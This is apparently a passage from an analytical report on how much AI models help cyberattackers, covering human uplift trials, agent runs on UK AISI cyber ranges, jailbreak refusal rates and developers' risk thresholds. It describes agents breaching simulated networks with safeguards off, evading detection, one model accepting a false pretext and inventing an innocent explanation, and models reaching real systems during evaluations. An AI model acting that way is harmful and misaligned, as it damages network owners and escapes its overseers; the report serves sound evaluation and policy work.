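Such a small difference could easily be due to chance, but the models may still have helped. The margin of error is about 7.5 points, so they could have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%, though a gain of 15 or 20 points is very unlikely. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that the models showed signs of helping with individual steps and that the overall result surprised many experts. It also considers the trial useful because it established how well novices do unaided, which people had disagreed about.

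*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that clumsiness with lab equipment only partly explains why language models didn't help novices more. It draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%.

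Wrong advice from the models had contributed to these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors and handle poorly written questions better, so they think a new trial might show more uplift.

The gap between written and practical results should be narrower for intrusions than for laboratory work, because an intruder works entirely at a keyboard and a model can both write and explain the code. But the person using a chatbot still has to run the code, understand why it failed and describe the failure accurately. RAND's participants mostly couldn't do enough of this to finish the harder chains.

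The age of the models matters at least as much. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that researchers measure how well people use AI now, while safety decisions depend on how well people will use it a few years after a model's release. Uplift trials take months to run and longer to publish. RAND's result was out of date in an important respect within a month of publication, when Sperisen and colleagues reported that an AI agent had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

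## What changes when an AI agent carries out the intrusion itself

The people with AI in RAND's trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. An agent takes over most of that work, and the person may only have to state the goal. The model chooses a command, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose the next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, until the model reaches the goal or the budget runs out.

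Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Expertise still helped, because Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject. But most novices in the uplift trials couldn't manage the "how", which is the part Claude mostly handled in these sessions.

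### Public information and the work of using it

The argument that the information is already public is weaker when an AI agent carries out the intrusion, because a public description of lateral movement isn't enough to move from one computer to the next. An intruder also has to find out which machines the network contains, which accounts work on them and why the last attempt failed. No public document contains those facts, because they are specific to the target.

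A lack of information probably wasn't the main obstacle for RAND's chatbot users either, since the chatbot could find and explain public techniques.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are using agent software designed for red teams, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC noted that they exploited no new weaknesses and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. It still thinks the agents made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, which suggests that agents can help attackers without giving them new information or tools. However, the NCSC was describing incidents and had no comparison group.

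The argument that the information is already public still holds fairly well for an expert who could do every step by hand, since an agent mostly saves that person time.

### RAND repeats its challenges with agents

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung.

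The results differ greatly from those of the human trial, but the models were newer and also ran as agents, so the test can't show how much each difference contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people the new models as chatbots and give the older models an agent's tools.

The test also didn't measure how well novices do with an agent, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference from such simple prompts, and it is more plausible given that the amateur breached 14 companies with vague instructions. But a beginner might not notice that a process has hung, or might stop the agent too early.

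One model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so its time and cost understate what the attack would have taken from a clean start. Similarly, a company that only partly repairs the damage from one intrusion could leave the next agent an easier job.

The agents solved every challenge, so any refusals can't have stopped them for long. In the human trial, half of the participants who had AI met at least one refusal. Neither result shows how the models would respond to a criminal, because the challenges were practice systems and therefore legitimate targets.

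### How a cyber range measures lateral movement

Capture-the-flag challenges leave out much of a real intrusion. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from them to cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks in which experts arrange computers, services and weaknesses into a chain of attacks. The chain begins at the point of entry to the network, which is roughly where a successful phishing email would put an attacker.

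Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on models' attack skills, divides an intrusion into seven stages that largely match the goals in MITRE's catalogue. The final objective is typically control of the network's central account system. When the objective is on a different machine from the starting point, an agent has to move laterally to reach it, so a completed run is direct evidence that it can. A challenge confined to one machine provides no evidence of this ability.

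Testers usually score an agent on a cyber range by the number of steps it completes and the share of runs it finishes. Neither score measures lateral movement separately. An agent that gets stuck on step 5 never attempts the lateral movement in step 20, so testers learn little from its low score about whether it could have moved laterally.

Finishing a long chain requires great reliability. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is:

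chance of finishing = pⁿ

On a range with 32 steps, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish about 19% of the time. At 98% it would finish 52% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore produce a large rise in completed attacks, though this is only a rough model because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry.

More computing power also helps an agent get further through an attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on a run added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. An attacker can therefore make some progress by paying for more computing power, without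 learning anything about security.

### AISI's results from April to December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step range that simulates a small, weakly defended corporate network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete an AISI range. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that recent gains weren't limited to one model family.

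*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance. If it was real, the formula above implies that the agent's success rate per step rose only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

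AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would multiply by about 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 5.9 at the later one.

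AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak route, so an agent has to find one that its builders didn't know about.

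AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models solved the range in every completed run.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. With twelve successes in twelve tries, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but even that would be a large improvement on a model that never succeeded. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

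At the average US wage used in the phishing calculations, $168 pays for about five hours of a person's time. Some news coverage compared the model's five-hour run with the five months AISI spent on the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the range, not attacking it. To estimate uplift, AISI would need to know how well human attackers do on the same network.

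Another problem for the public-information argument is that the models relied partly on knowledge they worked out during the attack. AISI observed them forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

#### A head start inside the network

A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started much like an intruder who already has a foothold. The error makes Zero Energy weaker evidence that the models can break in from outside. It affects the evidence on lateral movement much less, since the models still had to get from that starting point to the objective. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

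The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models less to search, but also fewer possible ways in. The models had no internet access during the test.

### Capability results with the safeguards off

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI states that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, but it isn't evidence that a member of the public could get either model to attack a company.

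Evidence on refusals has to come from other tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

A model that refuses more reliably can still pose more risk if it is also more capable. Suppose attackers get past the refusals at these rates and then attack a network like Zero Energy. With Sol, 41 attackers in 100 would get help, but based on AISI's results, none would succeed. With Astra, only 8 or 9 would get help, but nearly all would succeed. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's jailbreak tests and AISI's range involve different requests, and attackers can try more than once.

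Agents also change when a refusal has to happen. A chatbot user needs many answers to complete an intrusion, and the model can refuse at any of them. An agent may work for 15 hours after a single instruction, so if it accepts a false claim of authorisation at the start, the user doesn't have to repeat it. But an agent sees far more evidence than a chatbot, such as company names, customer records and signs that the systems are in daily use. A well-trained agent could use that evidence to recognise a pretext and stop. It is uncertain whether it would, because the model in the bulk-email case saw the names of other companies and made up an innocent explanation.

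Researchers have mostly tested how well agents attack. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* criticises existing benchmarks for neglecting when an agent should refuse. Testers could help address this by running an agent through a cyber range twice, once with its safeguards on and an unverified claim of permission, and once with its safeguards off. Comparing the results would show how much of the agent's capability someone could access by falsely claiming permission.

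Tests without safeguards are more relevant for attackers who use open-weight models, since those attackers can remove a model's refusals. In its 2025 tests, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and the gap had narrowed by February 2026. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Defenders who respond

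Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for an intruder and respond. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access once somebody noticed them.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has the most relevant evidence on this question. In its simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 94%. On tests of evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but barely better at staying hidden. Irregular also found that Astra wasn't capable of successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

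Sol's 94% also shows how much a score depends on the test, since the same model failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

Poor evasion matters more in a long attack. In a hypothetical case where each action has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, an agent that takes 200 actions will set off at least one 87% of the time. At 0.1% per action, that falls to 18%. An agent that learns about a network by experimenting is likely to produce a lot of activity that defenders can detect.

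An alarm protects the network only if somebody acts on it in time. A security team that leaves at 5 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. is away for 16 hours, slightly longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve time. A team working around the clock would have several chances to interrupt the same attack.

Real security teams also miss intrusions by people. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which red teams from the US cybersecurity agency gained broad control of two organisations' networks. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often defenders fail, but these tests are a reason not to assume that an active team would have stopped the agents.

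Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost far more and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill. Losing narrowly to a strong team is better evidence of an agent's ability than beating a weak one.

### Unfamiliar networks

An attacker's agent usually starts with little knowledge of the target, and older agents did badly without directions. SC Media reported on tests in which agents solved nine security challenges when researchers told them where to look. When they faced the whole range of possible targets with less guidance, they couldn't solve the same nine, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between parts of the target and rarely followed a promising lead far enough.

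Newer agents seem to cope better. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes a test of 19 models on 300 servers. The models had no knowledge specific to the targets, and the best success rate was 69.3%. The researchers controlled the servers, so this rate isn't the share of real servers an agent could break into. Breaking into one server also doesn't show that an agent could cross a network. Zero Energy is better evidence of that ability, because the models had to find a route that nobody had planned.

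Security evaluations have also produced some unintended results on real networks. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) recounts that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These cases show that agents can succeed outside a practice network, but they don't give a success rate, since agents that tried and failed would have attracted less attention.

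### The matching gain for defenders

A company can run the same kind of agent on its own systems and fix what it finds. Intertek (2026) describes a British exercise in which teams spent a month using leading models to scan code from nine government organisations for weaknesses. Tests like RAND's and AISI's measure only how well agents attack, so they can't show whether an average company has become easier or harder to break into.

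Defenders have clearly gained something. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said developers of the widely used operating system Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Horne was concerned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, not that AI has invented new kinds of attack.

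A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. An agent that can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours would be most dangerous to organisations that take weeks to update. Hospitals and factories often have good reason to delay updates, which can break equipment they depend on.

Defenders also have to be more careful with agents than attackers do. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another target, but a company whose agent crashes one of its own servers has caused itself an outage. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result.

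Early evidence on whether attackers or defenders are ahead is mixed. In September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, and observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These observations are compatible because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise quickly while the total rose much less.

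## What size and kind of uplift counts as meaningful

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under a definition it had published in April 2025, and other large developers have similar definitions. To decide how much help is too much, a developer has to settle who gets the help, for which task, and what that person could have used instead. It also has to settle how large the improvement is, how many people get it and how much damage they could do.

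The same result can look alarming or trivial depending on these choices. In RAND's trial, novices with AI did 18 percentage points better on the easiest attack, but almost nobody completed the harder ones. That result matters much more to someone worried about many minor break-ins than to someone worried about attacks on power stations.

### What the developers' thresholds specify

The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds of the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies, which the Forum compiled in February 2026. Meta's entry comes from a newer document, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the entries for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are as they stood in January 2026. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

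| Developer | What the model must be able to do | Whom it helps | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give "material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them | A moderately skilled person | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified | None |
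| Meta | Contribute substantially to a very damaging intrusion, to automated zero-day attacks on popular software, or to large-scale fraud | Not specified | What is feasible without frontier AI |
| Microsoft (High) | Give "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | A person of low to medium skill | None |
| OpenAI (High) | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Not specified | None |

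None of the six thresholds gives a number for the size of the uplift. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave each developer to use its own judgement, which makes companies hard to compare. Two developers could get the same result from the same trial and disagree about whether their models had reached a threshold. The Forum also found little agreement on what counts as "best practice" security, although several thresholds depend on whether a model can attack well-defended targets.

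Before agreeing on a number, the developers would have to agree on whether to measure uplift as a ratio or as a difference in success rates. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 1% on a hard attack, and from 41% to 59% on an easy one. The first is a tenfold increase but adds only 9 successes per 1,000 attempts. The second is less than a 1.5-fold increase but adds 180. A rule that a model must not double anyone's success rate would therefore prohibit only the first increase.

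Meta comes closest to setting a number, though its number measures the difficulty of the task, not the uplift. Its zero-day threshold covers flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, on average. Meta also changed its threshold for intrusions, which used to require a model to compromise a company with best-practice protection, such as fully patched software. The new version requires only security typical for that kind of target, but adds that the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A model could therefore meet the technical part of the new threshold sooner, but Meta still has to judge how much damage would follow.

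Most of the thresholds focus on people with limited skill. The Forum notes that they generally leave out highly skilled and well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but can do the most harm. Microsoft's top level is a partial exception because it includes helping an expert group carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. It is Critical if it can develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry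 out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's High threshold mainly reflects its stated concern that automation would increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and tip the balance against defenders. The Critical threshold is for unprecedented threats.

Neither level's definition includes a novice or a comparison group. OpenAI's High level for biology includes both. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A trial like RAND's would be directly relevant to that kind of threshold, but much less relevant to OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which a model can cross by doing the work itself.

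OpenAI also measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Refusal training therefore can't keep a model below a capability threshold, but it counts later as one of the safeguards that OpenAI must show are good enough before release.

#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for the then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI began to act without having found that Astra had reached that level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

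This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on the company's legal duties, says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

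The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but the published expert-led results cover only one browser and one operating system. Such software may run on very many computers, so OpenAI's reading is defensible, though it involved judgement. The UK AI Security Institute's results on the Zero Energy range later supported the rating with evidence about whole attacks.

The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it was still planning the update. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, while smaller-scale work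 continued. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out much of what a Critical model requires while preparing one for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that release on September 3.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at Critical in November. The framework has no level above Critical, so the rating can't show how much models at that level differ in capability. For these models, the quality of the safeguards now matters more than the rating.

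### Uplift over what?

The baseline for measuring uplift can be the tools of a fixed year, the tools anyone can get today without AI, or today's tools including AI models that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares some of these choices for biological weapons. In May 2025, OpenAI used the tools of 2021 and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon compared models with what was publicly available at the time.

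A baseline that moves with each release can make every new model look harmless. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards when a model raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points. Without AI, 10% of novices succeed at some attack. Four models then come out in turn:

| Model | Novices who succeed with it | Gain over tools without AI | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
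| A | 16% | 6 points | 6 points |
| B | 23% | 13 points | 7 points |
| C | 31% | 21 points | 8 points |
| D | 40% | 30 points | 9 points |

The developer needs stronger safeguards from model B onwards if it measures uplift against the fixed baseline. If it compares each model only with the previous one, it never needs them, even though novices have become four times as likely to succeed. The Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and warns that it can hide a rise in total capability that society ought to respond to.

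The moving baseline is still right for some decisions. If everybody can already use model C and nobody can withdraw it, withholding model D prevents only the last 9 points. A developer that claimed to prevent all 30 would exaggerate what its safeguards achieve, and might inconvenience many defenders for a small benefit. The Forum also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes. A developer could report both figures, using the fixed one to track total danger and the moving one to measure what a particular release adds.

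#### Models that anyone can download

Whether an earlier model belongs in the baseline depends on whether attackers can really use it. Suppose model C is available only through its developer's website, and its safeguards stop nine out of ten malicious novices. On average, these novices succeed 12.1% of the time:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 31% = 12.1%

An unprotected model D would then add about 28 points. If C's weights are public, attackers can remove its refusals and succeed 31% of the time, so D adds 9 points. Under the 10-point rule, D crosses the threshold only in the first case. A developer that includes its competitors' well-protected models in the baseline will underestimate what its own unprotected model would add.

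Uplift over open-weight models is also temporary. In the UK institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. If one catches up with D after eight months, restricting D prevents only the additional attacks that would have happened in those months. With 1,000 novices trying each month, a 9-point gain would mean 720 extra successes over the eight months. The delay is more useful if defenders use it to fix their systems.

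Any company that releases model weights has an awkward incentive, because each release raises the baseline and makes the company's next model appear to add less. Meta, which has released many open-weight models, mostly avoids this problem in its cyber thresholds by comparing costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI. That baseline still moves as ordinary hacking tools improve, but another company's frontier model doesn't raise it.

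### What California's law leaves out

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them choose their own capability thresholds.

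The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if substantially similar information is already publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. A textbook or security website therefore counts as such a source, but a rival's open-weight model does not. This rules out one version of the moving baseline, in which a developer could discount a new model's risks because an earlier model already outputs similar information.

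The exclusion covers information, so it does little to protect a developer whose agent carries out an attack. The cyberattack part of the definition covers only attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who follows a chatbot's advice and does the work himself seems to fall outside it, however much the advice helped. This part of the law therefore does not address most of the uplift that human trials measure.

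OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet this law and the EU's rules. The document uses a harm threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI can therefore classify a $2 billion attack as catastrophic for legal purposes even though it falls far below the harm the *Preparedness Framework* is mainly designed to prevent.

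The newer document also has three tiers for cyberattacks. The upper two largely repeat High and Critical. The lowest covers help equivalent to public resources, but it also covers "material technical assistance" to live attacks that use known methods. OpenAI lists coordinated campaigns against several organisations as an example. A model in the lowest tier may therefore still give an attacker more than they could find online.

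### A thousand novices and one expert group

A small gain can matter more than a large one if many people receive the small gain, or if the person who receives it can do enormous damage. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh cumulative uplift across many novices against uplift that lets one actor carry out a very large attack.

Suppose 1,000 novices each attempt an easy attack, and AI raises their success rate by 18 percentage points, the gain RAND estimated for its easiest chain. That produces 180 more successes. An expert group makes one attempt at a much more serious attack, and AI raises its chance of success by 1 point, which adds 0.01 of an expected success. The harm per success is invented in each row:

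| Who gains | Expected extra successes | Harm per success | Expected extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices, by 18 points | 180 | $100,000 | $18 million |
| One expert group, by 1 point | 0.01 | $100 million | $1 million |
| One expert group, by 1 point | 0.01 | $1.8 billion | $18 million |
| One expert group, by 1 point | 0.01 | $10 billion | $100 million |

The expert group's gain matters more only if each of its successes does over 18,000 times as much harm as a novice's. That ratio is plausible, since estimates of the damage from NotPetya, the malware that spread worldwide in 2017, are around $10 billion. If the group attacks 20 targets a year instead of one, the break-even point falls to $90 million per success.

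Neither kind of uplift is clearly more important. A developer that tests only novices will miss the case in the last row of the table, but even a trial with experts could hardly detect a gain of 1 percentage point. With success rates near 50%, researchers would need roughly 39,000 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Developers will therefore probably have to judge the risk from expert groups by other means, such as testing what a model can do by itself.

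The figure of 180 also depends on generous assumptions. RAND's participants attacked practice systems, and a real attack of similar difficulty might earn a criminal far less than $100,000, or nothing. Novices would often attack the same poorly defended companies, and two break-ins at one company don't necessarily do twice the damage. Defenders would notice a wave of similar attacks and fix the weakness behind them.

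Other effects push the total up. If AI also attracts new attackers, there might be 3,000 novices instead of 1,000. Companies that investigate break-ins have limited staff, so if 180 more victims need help in the same month, everyone waits longer and each attack may do more damage.

Harm definitions based on a single incident leave out almost all cumulative uplift. If each extra successful break-in did $100,000 of damage, it would take 10,000 of them to do $1 billion of damage, and about 56,000 novices to produce them. Each break-in would still fall far short of $1 billion, so under SB 53 the total could keep rising without ever becoming a catastrophic risk, unless the attacks were connected closely enough to count as one incident. OpenAI's High level is better suited to cumulative uplift because it is about the volume of attacks.

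### Ordinary phishing falls below most thresholds

These thresholds are far from being rules about what a model should answer, as phishing shows. In the Forum's table, Microsoft rates helping low-skilled people with "low-level spoofing, phishing, or social engineering attacks" as Medium, the second of four levels. Phishing doesn't appear in the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

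The payroll email from the first section would also do badly on the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. The harm must be severe, which one stolen password usually isn't. It must be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, but phishing was already common then. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy, but a company can often reset a stolen password before anyone uses it.

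OpenAI's "net new" test also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or for that cost. Millions of individually researched emails might therefore pass the test when a few convincing ones would not, though they would still have to cause severe harm.

Developers' usage policies forbid phishing and fraud even when a model is rated below High. OpenAI notes that its wider safeguards cover many harms less severe than those its framework addresses. Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a whole model needs stronger protection, and usage policies to govern individual requests. A model rated below High can therefore be right to refuse to write a phishing email, even if the email would cause only a few thousand dollars of loss.

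Of the six, only Meta has a threshold that covers large-scale fraud and names phishing. The threat is a scam operation in which AI automates some combination of choosing victims, writing messages, building trust over time, avoiding detection and moving money. To meet the threshold, the operation must take significantly less cost or time than would be feasible without frontier AI, and must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also lists highly personalised phishing "at massive scale with a high success rate" as a capability that could contribute to serious intrusions.

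Cheaper emails alone would probably not reach this threshold, even though AI made each click between 4 and 55 times cheaper in the German university experiment. Meta's examples of abilities that would enable large-scale fraud are laundering money through long chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of fake profiles. If a gang already gets more clicks than it can turn into money, it gains little from getting more.

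Meta's threshold covers many small losses that add up to a serious one, which the single-incident definitions don't. Its weakness is again the word "significant", because Meta gives no figure for the financial loss or the saving.

### Ways to measure uplift better

#### The cost of an attack and its bottlenecks

In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers proposed judging models by how much they reduce the cost of an attack, especially at the steps that are now hardest. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar "bottleneck assessment", in which a developer identifies the steps that hold attackers back, then tests whether the model performs them significantly better than other available resources. The Forum's list of such steps includes finding zero-days, writing complex malware and moving laterally through a network.

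Bottlenecks matter because speeding up a short step saves little time overall. For example, an intrusion might take a skilled person 100 hours: 10 to research the target, 2 to write the phishing email, 60 to get through the network and 28 to steal and sell the data. A model that writes the email ten times faster would save 1.8 hours, while one that halves the time spent in the network would save 30.

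Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the cost of each successful attack:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

At the average US wage used in the phishing section ($34.55 an hour) and a 5% chance of success, each success costs about $69,000. Writing the email faster reduces that to about $68,000, and working faster inside the network reduces it to about $48,000. If the model also doubled the chance of success, the cost would fall to about $24,000. Cost per success combines capability and throughput, which neither a success rate nor a time saving does alone.

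Measuring uplift by how much a model reduces the cost of an attack works less well for novices. If a beginner can't get through the network at all without the model, that step has no baseline cost to compare against. The measure also doesn't show how attackers will respond. If the cost falls by 30%, the number of attacks might barely change or might double, depending on how many people were almost ready to try.

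Once a model makes it easy to get through a network, the bottleneck may shift to stealing the data unnoticed or selling it, and the developer has to redo its analysis. The comparison also often lacks data on human performance, as it does for Zero Energy.

#### Probabilities instead of pass or fail

A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold limits what the model can do. The Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct measure of danger but the hardest to apply reliably, because the estimates are very uncertain. A Bayesian version includes this uncertainty in the rule. The developer assigns a probability to each possible size of uplift, updates these probabilities using test results, and strengthens its safeguards if the probability of an unacceptable uplift is too high.

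For example, suppose a gain of more than 10 points is unacceptable. RAND estimated an 18-point gain for novices, and the section on intrusions gave that estimate an illustrative 22-point margin of error. With those figures, an analyst who considered all gains equally plausible beforehand would put the chance of an unacceptable gain at about 76%, even though the estimated gain would not be statistically significant.

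A sceptical analyst who expected no effect, and was 95% sure that AI would change the success rate by less than 20 points either way, would now put the chance at about 39%. The two analysts would disagree about what to do if the developer's threshold for acting is 50%, but agree if it is 20%. A lower threshold therefore makes the decision depend less on whose assumptions the developer uses, though it will also cause more false alarms.

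A developer could choose starting assumptions that give the answer it wants, though it could guard against this by publishing them before the test or asking outsiders to set them. A more serious problem is that the risk also depends on the number of attackers and the harm per success, which are even harder to estimate. A figure such as 3.7% calculated from guesses about them can look much more reliable than it is.

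#### Marginal risk

NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models favours assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with the alternatives. This keeps developers from attributing harm to a model when it would have happened anyway. This approach matters especially for open-weight models, whose benefits are easily lost if every harmful answer counts against them, even when a search engine provides the same information.

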